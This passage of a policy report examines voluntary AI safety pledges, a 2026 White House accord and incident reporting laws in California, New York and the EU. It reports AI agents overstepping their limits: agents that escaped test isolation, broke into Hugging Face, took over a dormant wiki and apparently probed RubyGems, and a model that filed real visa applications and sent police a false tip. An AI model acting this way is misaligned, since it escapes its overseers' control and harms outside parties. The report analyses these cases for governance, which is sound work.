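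### Harm that outlasts the system

Permanently withdrawing a system does not reverse its earlier decisions. Ehsan and colleagues (2022) called what remains the "algorithmic imprint", in a paper of that name. They studied the algorithm that standardised A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the exams. After worldwide protests, exam boards rescinded the algorithm's grades and used teachers' assessments instead. Through 47 interviews over more than a year in Bangladesh, where students also take A-levels, Ehsan and colleagues found that removing the algorithm had not undone its effects on the institutions and routines that students, parents and teachers depended on.

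Those students at least got new grades. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues examined where an organisation abandoned an algorithm already in use, it did not reconsider the algorithm's past decisions. As far as they could tell, employers did not look again at rejected CVs, and officials did not reopen closed child welfare investigations.

Financial compensation was even rarer. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. In Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's home care, a lawsuit settlement required the state to pay $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing. In Idaho, a lawsuit settlement guaranteed that people whose care an algorithm had cut would keep their original budgets. Johnson and colleagues found no organisation that had compensated people for psychological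 or other non-material harm.

Staff may also go on using an algorithm's categories and thresholds as informal "best practices" after its removal, according to *AI Debris* (2026). One of the paper's examples is a hiring tool that Amazon discontinued because it could not reliably correct the tool's bias against women. Recruiters had reportedly consulted the tool's recommendations without relying on them alone, and a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. The paper's claim is plausible, but the Amazon case doesn't demonstrate it. No independent auditor examined the tool and Amazon published no account of what went wrong, so outsiders can't tell which applicants lost out or whether recruiters' judgement changed.

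A company that promises to withdraw a system, but not to review the system's past decisions, can keep its promise without reversing any applicant's rejection.

### A withdrawal that lasted

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Two days later the company apologised and wrote that it would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. The following week Tay briefly reappeared and sent a stream of odd tweets, which Microsoft attributed to an accident during testing. It has stayed offline since then, for more than ten years.

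In December 2016 Microsoft launched Zo, another chatbot for casual conversation, which tried to avoid subjects such as politics and religion. Microsoft retired it in 2019. Zo looks more like a second attempt with added safeguards than a quiet reversal of the withdrawal under another name, and releasing a safer successor is a reasonable way to repair a chatbot.

Microsoft promised little when it withdrew Tay and expressly kept open the possibility of a return. The withdrawal has lasted anyway, probably because nobody had much to gain from reviving a name that people associated with racism. By contrast, IBM had a government contract to win, and Meta had glasses to sell. In these cases, commercial interest seems to explain the outcome better than the wording of the promise, though a handful of well-known examples can't establish a rule.

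### The case for voluntary repair

The main reason to accept voluntary repairs, even though they are fragile, is that they can happen faster than binding ones. According to Johnson and colleagues, Oregon's Department of Human Services decided to stop using a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation of it. The pilot had been running for four years. In every case they studied where a court or government agency forced a system out under existing law, the decision took significantly longer, sometimes several years. The lawyers for people in Idaho who lost care worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before they got their settlement.

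That comparison makes voluntary action look somewhat better than it is, because disputes tend to reach court when the organisation has refused to back down. Oregon's department also faced some outside pressure, since a US senator contacted it with questions about racial bias immediately after the article appeared. Still, a company can switch off a chatbot in minutes, and one that is giving people dangerous advice can do a lot of harm in the time it takes to prepare a lawsuit.

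Voluntary action also needs no proof of fault. IBM and Amazon restricted their facial recognition sales without waiting for a court to find that they had broken the law. Companies can act on a suspicion too weak to persuade a judge, or on a harm that no law covers. If every precaution became a permanent legal duty, some companies would surely take fewer.

The remaining advantage of a voluntary repair is that the company can undo it if it proves harmful. When Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition, blind and visually impaired users lost a feature that named people in photo descriptions. Pesenti put the share of photos affected at about 4% and acknowledged the trade-off. If the loss had been worse than expected, Meta could have looked for another way to provide the names without asking a court to amend an order.

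Outsiders can judge a change only if they know about it, and quick informal repairs often leave little record. Johnson and colleagues describe a Zoom user whose tweet about virtual backgrounds failing on darker skin went viral. Zoom invited him to a call, and he came away believing the company was serious about fixing the problem, but nobody else learned what, if anything, Zoom had agreed to do. In the cases the researchers studied, complaints that organisations settled privately were less likely to lead to a fix.

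A duty to give notice would preserve much of this flexibility. California's memorandum with OpenAI already requires notice of changes to the safety committee's authority. A company could accept the same duty for its repairs and remain free to change them.

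## Pledges to governments that carry no penalty

The White House obtained safety pledges from AI companies in 2023 and again in 2026, and neither set carried a penalty for breaking it. A promise to a government can be just as voluntary as one made in a blog post, though it can look more solid because the officials who received it may ask about it later.

### How companies scored on their 2023 pledges

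In July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks
- guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run)
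- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- work on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

They intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

These pledges weren't repairs, since no particular incident prompted them, but they are useful here because researchers later checked them company by company. Nobody has done that for a broad sample of promised repairs.

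*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, AIES 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. One is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. The researchers searched each company's public documents up to 31 December 2024 and awarded a point wherever they found sufficient evidence. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

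| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

These scores average 52.5%. The paper's own average is 53.3%, a difference of only four points out of 480, so one of the listed scores is probably slightly wrong. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company signed at least 15 months before it.

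A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. The clearest example is guarding model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%, but a company with excellent defences may have good reason not to describe them. Companies also can't always reveal what they have told a government. And because Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, a company that had buried or deleted the relevant page could lose the point.

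The scores can also overstate how well companies did. Fourteen got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

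The study also cannot show which actions companies took because of the pledge and which they would have taken anyway. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good marketing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

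The White House had created no way to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify the results. For example, each company could issue a report six months after signing.

When Donald Trump succeeded Biden, he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments that the Biden administration had secured from companies. The Biden White House had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but the officials who were supposed to do this had left.

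### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Trump hosted representatives of the major AI companies at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

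The accord contains four commitments:

1. Companies will adopt controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. They will give internal staff enough authority to oversee this.
3. They will submit to independent outside audits.
4. An independent committee of each company's board will review its progress.

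Trump described the safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers as "morally binding," but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

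Early reports differed on whether a law would follow. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. Duball wrote that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters the accord was "a start".

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments with deadlines. (SpaceX, xAI's parent company, now appears in xAI's place.)

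| Deadline | What each company will do | What the deadline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What the team may stop or change |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How demanding the minimum is |
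| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of board members, which will check compliance | What follows if the committee finds a failure, or doesn't meet |

The dates make the accord easier to check. In early January, a journalist can ask all six companies to name their auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But the deadlines mostly cover preparations. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, publish a roadmap that runs to 2029, and meet every year-end deadline without changing how it tests its models. The last item is weaker still, because it commits companies only to aim to hold a meeting.

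The companies and the task force also haven't finished defining the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). That definition could matter more than any of the dates. If it includes test environments, an auditor might check whether OpenAI follows its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, provided OpenAI shares the records. If the definition excludes them, OpenAI could pass its audit without anyone examining the kind of system its agents escaped from.

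### The visa applications

The task force had taken a firmer position in October, after an incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a department official said that none of the applications had been processed and that the model had not hacked the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

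Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, attributes the visa applications to practice environments that failed to load. If that is right, the model was doing an exercise on a real government website because the imitation site hadn't loaded.

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It gave the task force the details on 9 October, and the task force issued a public statement the same day. The statement told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, remedy any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and adopt "concrete safeguards" to prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it added. The task force also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected organisations, and to provide "remediation services" to those organisations and to any Americans harmed.

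On paper, the statement went further than the accord, which is about preventing incidents. It demanded repairs after incidents and, according to Curi and colleagues, applied to every AI company. The task force warned that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but it named no penalty for either.

Anthropic has responded to the incidents by revising how it evaluates models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The statement sets no test for whether the revision counts as a concrete safeguard, and it doesn't provide for anyone to check in six months whether Anthropic still follows the new process.

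### What legal authority the task force had

In the United States, an executive body generally needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to impose duties on private companies. The October statement refers to the government's responsibility to protect its systems and national security, and to a "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured with the leading AI companies, but it cites no statute.

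The memorandum is presumably the September accord, which is a weak basis for a mandatory duty. None of the accord's four commitments, as reported, requires a company to notify anyone of an incident. Even if one did, the accord is voluntary, so it couldn't make notification compulsory for its signatories, let alone for other companies. The title "memorandum of understanding" doesn't determine whether an agreement is binding, since California's memorandum with OpenAI has the same title and disputes over it can go to court.

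Curi and colleagues immediately pointed out that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. Four days later, Gold (2026) described it in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. On 15 October, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter, so it may have issued its first directive before it had one. A charter can settle who belongs to a task force and what they work on, but it can't give them power over private companies that the law doesn't already provide.

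Some members of the task force have legal powers in their other jobs. One vice-chair, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court and is already investigating AI developers. Another, Emil Michael, is an undersecretary at the Pentagon, a large buyer of technology. An agency might therefore look more closely at a company that ignored the October statement. But the agency would have to act under its own laws, and a court would consider whether the company had broken those laws, because disregarding a White House statement is not in itself an offence.

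Companies may also comply because they fear less formal consequences. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman) describes an October filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Anthropic warned that government bodies might single it out for investigations, licensing restrictions or visa action against its staff. Such pressure can work, but it is a poor substitute for a penalty because Anthropic traced the risk to its lobbying and public statements on AI policy, which are unrelated to whether it fixes its tests. A company in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, whether or not its safeguards are good.

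### The accord and the statement against the five conditions

| Condition | The accord, with its December deadlines | The October statement |
|---|---|---|
| A specific duty | Partly: hiring an auditor is a clear act, but each company sets its own minimum standards | Partly: disclosure is a clear act, but the statement doesn't define an incident or an adequate remedy |
| Someone entitled to demand it | Nobody outside the company | The task force claims to be, without citing a law |
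| A way to check it | Yes, in outline: an auditor and a board committee | No: it relies on companies to report themselves |
| A cost for breach | None beyond embarrassment and political displeasure | None named |
| A duration that survives changes of policy or owner | No: a company can withdraw | No: a later administration can drop the demand |

The accord is strongest on checking, where it improves on the 2023 commitments. An auditor with proper access can see things that Wang and colleagues could not have found in public documents. But none of the December deadlines requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. If an auditor reports a serious gap and the board committee decides not to fix it, people outside the company may not find out, and they will have no right to object.

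The statement depends on self-reporting, which is a serious weakness. The visa form accepted the model's applications like anyone else's, and the State Department seems to have learned where they came from only when Anthropic called. A company that expected trouble from a disclosure could have kept quiet, with a fair chance that the department would never connect the applications to an AI test. Penalizing companies for not reporting would help only if someone could detect unreported incidents.

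Companies continue to sign such pledges. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had hosted a meeting. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles. They promote "a human-centred approach" to AI, which is so vague that an auditor could check very little against it.

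### Why the administration prefers agreement to regulation

Trump gave two main reasons for relying on companies. He told reporters that AI models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into" them, and he praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who used the models for harm.

There is also a practical case for voluntary agreements. Congress is deadlocked on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by a House task force. A law drafted this year might soon be outdated too, whereas six companies and the White House could revise an accord quickly. Wang and colleagues criticise the 2023 commitments but acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than minimising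 legal risk. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

Trump's argument from complexity is weaker than his other one, because the accord depends on outsiders having access to the models. If an external auditor can assess a company's controls, an auditor working for a regulator could do so too, given the same access and expertise. The government may well have too few people with that expertise now, which is a reason to hire more.

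His reliance on law enforcement makes sense for criminals who misuse AI, but it fits the incidents of 2026 less well. No human told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and nobody appears to have wanted Anthropic's model to apply for real visas. The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible in cases like these, but the law on developers' responsibility is unsettled. Duball reports that Anthropic's own prospectus cited a lack of clarity about which laws might apply to harms from chatbots.

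Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He argued that the race pushes companies to make unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences. Critics of self-policing gained a new example on the day of the signing, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

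Pascal's point about the race is the hardest for the administration to answer. In principle, an agreement among rivals could slow a race, since a company gives up less by pausing to fix its controls if its competitors pause too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the White House meeting that developers were "moving together as one". But each company would need to know that the others were complying, and without published audits it would have to take their word for it. It would also have to accept that the agreement didn't cover Microsoft and Amazon, which hadn't signed.

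## Incident reporting duties and what follows a report

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public body about certain incidents within a set time. The White House cited no law when it told AI companies in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately. California and the European Union already had laws requiring some disclosure, and New York's takes effect in January. A reporting duty can help make a promised repair enforceable, because an official who knows about an incident can ask months later what the company did about it. But none of the reporting duties for the most advanced general-purpose models requires the company to fix anything, and California's did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

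### California: a short report and a secret file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

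There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

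A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

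The report can be brief. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or describe a repair. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but isn't required to.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review the incident reports developers send. It may forward them to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't require it to investigate, reply or check on the company later. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, though the office doesn't have to review their reports. All the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

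The Legislature and governor will get an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. So few companies train models on this scale that officials may have to leave out a great deal to avoid identifying them. The summary is therefore unlikely to show whether a particular company made a particular fix.

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) for up to $1 million per failure to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duty, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

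Criticising SB 53 for not requiring repairs is only partly fair, because the law had a different purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. They think California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Soon after the law passed, the advocacy group ARI criticised it more harshly in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objecting that it has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The same problem affects incident reporting, since an office that hears about incidents mainly from developers can't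 easily tell when a developer has failed to report one.

### New York: less time, and possible follow-up

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was finalized on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of its text comes from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the original bill or replace it entirely with California's law, then settled for a mixture of the two. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically and require the same four items in an incident report.

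The deadline is much shorter, though. Developers have 72 hours from when they determine, or reasonably believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to a summary by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Because reasonable belief is enough to start the clock, it is harder for developers to delay a report by prolonging their internal inquiry. As in California, the limit is 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent.

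The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to PolicyRisk, this office can make rules, including ones that require follow-up reports after an incident. This power is the closest either state comes to dealing with repairs. The office could, for example, require a company to state every six months whether a promised safeguard was still running. But the office doesn't open until January, and a reporting rule would not require the company to keep the safeguard.

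Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, another legislation tracker. Only the state can enforce the Act. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that people harmed by an incident have no right to sue under it.

### The European Union: two duties

The EU's AI Act contains one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

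Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of ..." relevant information about serious incidents "and possible corrective measures to address them", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine companies for breaching it until August 2026.

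The company must tell the AI Office about "possible" measures to address the incident, but the clause doesn't oblige it to choose one or carry it out. A company that drops a measure might instead breach a neighbouring clause, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission seems to expect more than a list of options. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said a provider has to be precise about the measures it intends to take. The AI Office could at least compare a precise description with what the company does later.

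Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, goes further. It requires the provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The developer guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* gives the final deadlines as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, ten days for a death, and two days for the most serious categories, such as widespread infringements. The first report can be incomplete. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), after reporting, the provider must immediately investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

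The provider must also avoid altering evidence in ways that could compromise a later evaluation, which can conflict with making a quick repair. An engineer who patches a hiring tool may erase the behaviour that the authority needs to examine, unless the company keeps a copy of the old version.

The consulting firm RSM gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, but that was before the EU amended the Act in 2026, so a provider should check the date against the current text.

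| Duty | Deadline | What the recipient must do with a report | What the duty requires on repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Review it and include it in an anonymised annual summary | Neither a fix nor a description of one |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Publish an anonymised annual report to state leaders from 2028 | Neither, unless the new office adds follow-up reports |
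| Article 55(1)(c) | "Without undue delay" | Nothing specified in the clause | A description of possible corrective measures |
| Article 73 | 15 days at most, less for deaths and the gravest categories | Act under separate supervisory powers | A fix: the provider must take corrective action |

The strongest duty therefore applies to high-risk systems, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on general-purpose models.

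### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

California officials said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason is fairly clear from the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

The first clause concerns the theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, and the third concerns loss of control. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but both clauses also require death or bodily injury, and neither occurred.

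The second clause comes closer to applying than it may appear, because its list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the harm was too small. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could contribute to the $1 billion threshold, but nothing in either company's account suggests losses of that size. A lawyer might argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise in a small way, since agents that can break into one company might contribute to a far larger attack. The more natural reading is that the harm itself has to be catastrophic.

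Only the fourth clause requires no injury or damage, but it does require deception, and escaping from a test environment isn't necessarily deceptive. OpenAI's monitoring software wasn't running on these tests, so the agents had no need to deceive it, although the isolation they escaped from was also a control. The exception for tests might not apply, because this test was designed to elicit hacking, not the deception of OpenAI. The clause also requires the behaviour to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company that would have to file the report is the first to decide whether it did.

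SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it, according to Pho. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The EU's threshold is lower, though less clear. Under Article 3(49), as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an AI system's failure counts as a serious incident if it causes one of four results, even indirectly:

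- **Death, or serious harm to a person's health.** Neither happened at Hugging Face.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Even if a platform for sharing AI models counts as critical infrastructure, Hugging Face reported no disruption of that kind.
- **Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights.** This is the most promising clause, because it is the only one that doesn't require the result to be serious. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If the five customer datasets contained personal data about Europeans, the agents' access to them could well qualify.
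- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, as Taylor Wessing summarises it, looks at things such as how permanent the damage is. Hugging Face still has the data that the agents copied, and it can replace stolen credentials, so this clause is a weaker fit.

OpenAI notified the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Their worry is understandable because all four clauses depend on an incident's result. If the same agents had escaped through the same flaw and reached a server with nothing important on it, OpenAI would have needed the same repair, but probably none of the clauses would have applied.

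### The German wiki and RubyGems

In September, two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents raised questions about the EU threshold. In the first, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a discussion forum. Bas Hennis, who writes for the training company Future Prep, assessed this incident against Article 3(49) (Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). He concluded that it fell below the threshold because nobody had died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

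A day later Hennis wrote that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the wiki anyway, and that Regnier had confirmed it. But on 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Euractiv is probably right, because it specialises in EU affairs and for this claim links to its own coverage of the Commission's warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box". Hennis attributes the same remark to Regnier, and may have mistaken a comment about the Hugging Face report for one about the wiki. If he was right, OpenAI reported an incident that the law didn't clearly require it to report.

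The second incident concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and said it couldn't confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

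Euractiv acknowledges that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, although its headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules. On the facts known in September, the RubyGems incident looks like a near miss, which the Act doesn't require companies to report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty rather narrowly, which is plausible because OpenAI reported only the most serious of the three incidents. By 24 November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

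In 2025, OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how providers can comply with the Act and includes some duties on near misses. Hennis points out that signatories must reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks from their models are no longer acceptable. The Code also lists monitoring public forums as one way to watch a model after release, and such monitoring might find a wiki full of agents' messages. But companies apply these provisions internally, so outsiders wouldn't normally learn that a near miss had prompted a reassessment, or what changed afterwards.

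GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes to close several of these gaps through mandatory reports on near misses, coverage of incidents during training and testing, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. Its last recommendation, which matters most for repairs, is that developers should have to plan how to fix a failure and that someone should follow up to make sure they have done so. Neither the American state laws nor Article 55(1)(c) includes that follow-up. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies decide how, when and what to report.

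The federal government may also set up a reporting system. The White House task force has put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. SB 53 could give such a process legal force. California's emergency office can designate federal rules or guidance that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting requirements. If a developer then chooses to follow the federal version, failing to meet it violates SB 53.

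### Lessons from nine other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares reporting systems in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They find that the systems usually either help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible. Few do both, because people are less willing to describe their mistakes to somebody who can fine them.

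Regulators usually run mandatory incident reporting systems, since they can act on the reports, while agencies without regulatory power tend to run systems meant for learning. California has mixed the two by requiring reports but sending them to an emergency agency with no general authority over how AI companies build or test their models. New York has chosen a department that already regulates banks and insurers, so it may find it more natural to ask a company what it has done since the incident.

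Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting improves behaviour even when it doesn't compel a repair. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints related to data breaches fell by 13.1%. SB 53 may well not have the same effect, because its reports go confidentially to an emergency office and companies have less reason to fear exposure.

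Vague thresholds cause similar trouble. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, they denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety. One carmaker later voluntarily recalled its vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. The AI Act's definition leaves room for the same kind of argument because, as DLA Piper notes, many of its terms are vague or undefined.

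A threshold based on harm also misses most of what could be learned. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but RubyGems and the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted suggest harmless failures are common enough to be worth collecting. However, a very low threshold could overwhelm an agency with trivial reports.

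In the more mature systems, investigators follow up a report by finding out what happened, analysts look for patterns, and organisations make changes and monitor whether they work. Wei and Heim judge that AI is still far from this, partly because the field has no agreed methods for investigating incidents. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation. Without one, an official who receives a list of corrective measures has to rely on the company's explanation of what went wrong, and may be unable to tell whether the proposed fix addresses the cause.

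### Do penalties discourage reporting?

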